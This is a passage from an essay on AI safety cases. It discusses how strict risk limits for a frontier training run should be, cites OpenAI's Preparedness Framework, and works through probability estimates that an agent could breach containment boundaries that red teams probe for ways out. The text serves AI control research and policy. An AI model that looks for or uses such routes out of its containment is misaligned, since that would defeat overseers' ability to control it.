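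Taking this burden seriously is expensive. OpenAI's halt after the September breach lasted 11 days, and Help Net Security reports that the tighter security requirements caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI complains that it must make these choices without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards, and argues that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes its call for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

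The standard of proof should also rise with the stakes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a system with "High" capability, and during development as well for a "Critical" one. Barrett and colleagues use three factors from car safety: severity, exposure and controllability. They wanted very strong evidence from Google DeepMind because the harm could be severe, many people could be exposed to it, and it was uncertain how well anyone could control the situation.

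Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of $10,000 from its run. If a breach would cost $1 million, it can accept a 1% chance of one. If a breach would cost $100 million, it can accept only a 0.01% chance. By the rule of three, it would need 300 million clean sessions to establish that by testing alone.

People disagree about whether such limits should be strict. Stelling and colleagues argue for explicit ones. A company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that level or notice when it rises. They recommend pairing each risk threshold with a required strength of safeguard, and pausing if the company can't provide it. A rule made in advance is harder to bend when a deadline is close. For example, the company could decide that any checkpoint able to find half of a set of planted flaws may run only in a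 cluster where a red team has found 95% of them.

The main argument against strict limits is that the numbers are too uncertain. With a 5% limit, the company's two boundaries would pass if a tenth of failures shared a cause and fail if a quarter did, and the company has no good evidence for either figure. A company could choose whichever assumption let it pass. Capability thresholds have a similar problem. OpenAI proposes to base its own partly on perplexity, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Feakins and colleagues add that turning safety cases into hard standards would defeat their purpose, because safety cases come from a form of regulation that sets goals and lets each developer argue how it has met them.

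That last objection is stronger against fixed methods than against fixed limits, since a regulator can insist on 1% and leave the company free to choose its evidence. The uncertainty in the numbers is a reason to require that a case stay under the limit across all reasonable assumptions. With two boundaries and no evidence about how an agent would use a way out, the company's lowest estimate is 2.8%. The estimate rises to about 14% if a quarter of failures share a cause and the red team had only a 30% chance of finding each way through. The whole range is above 1%, so the company cannot start the run under its present claim.
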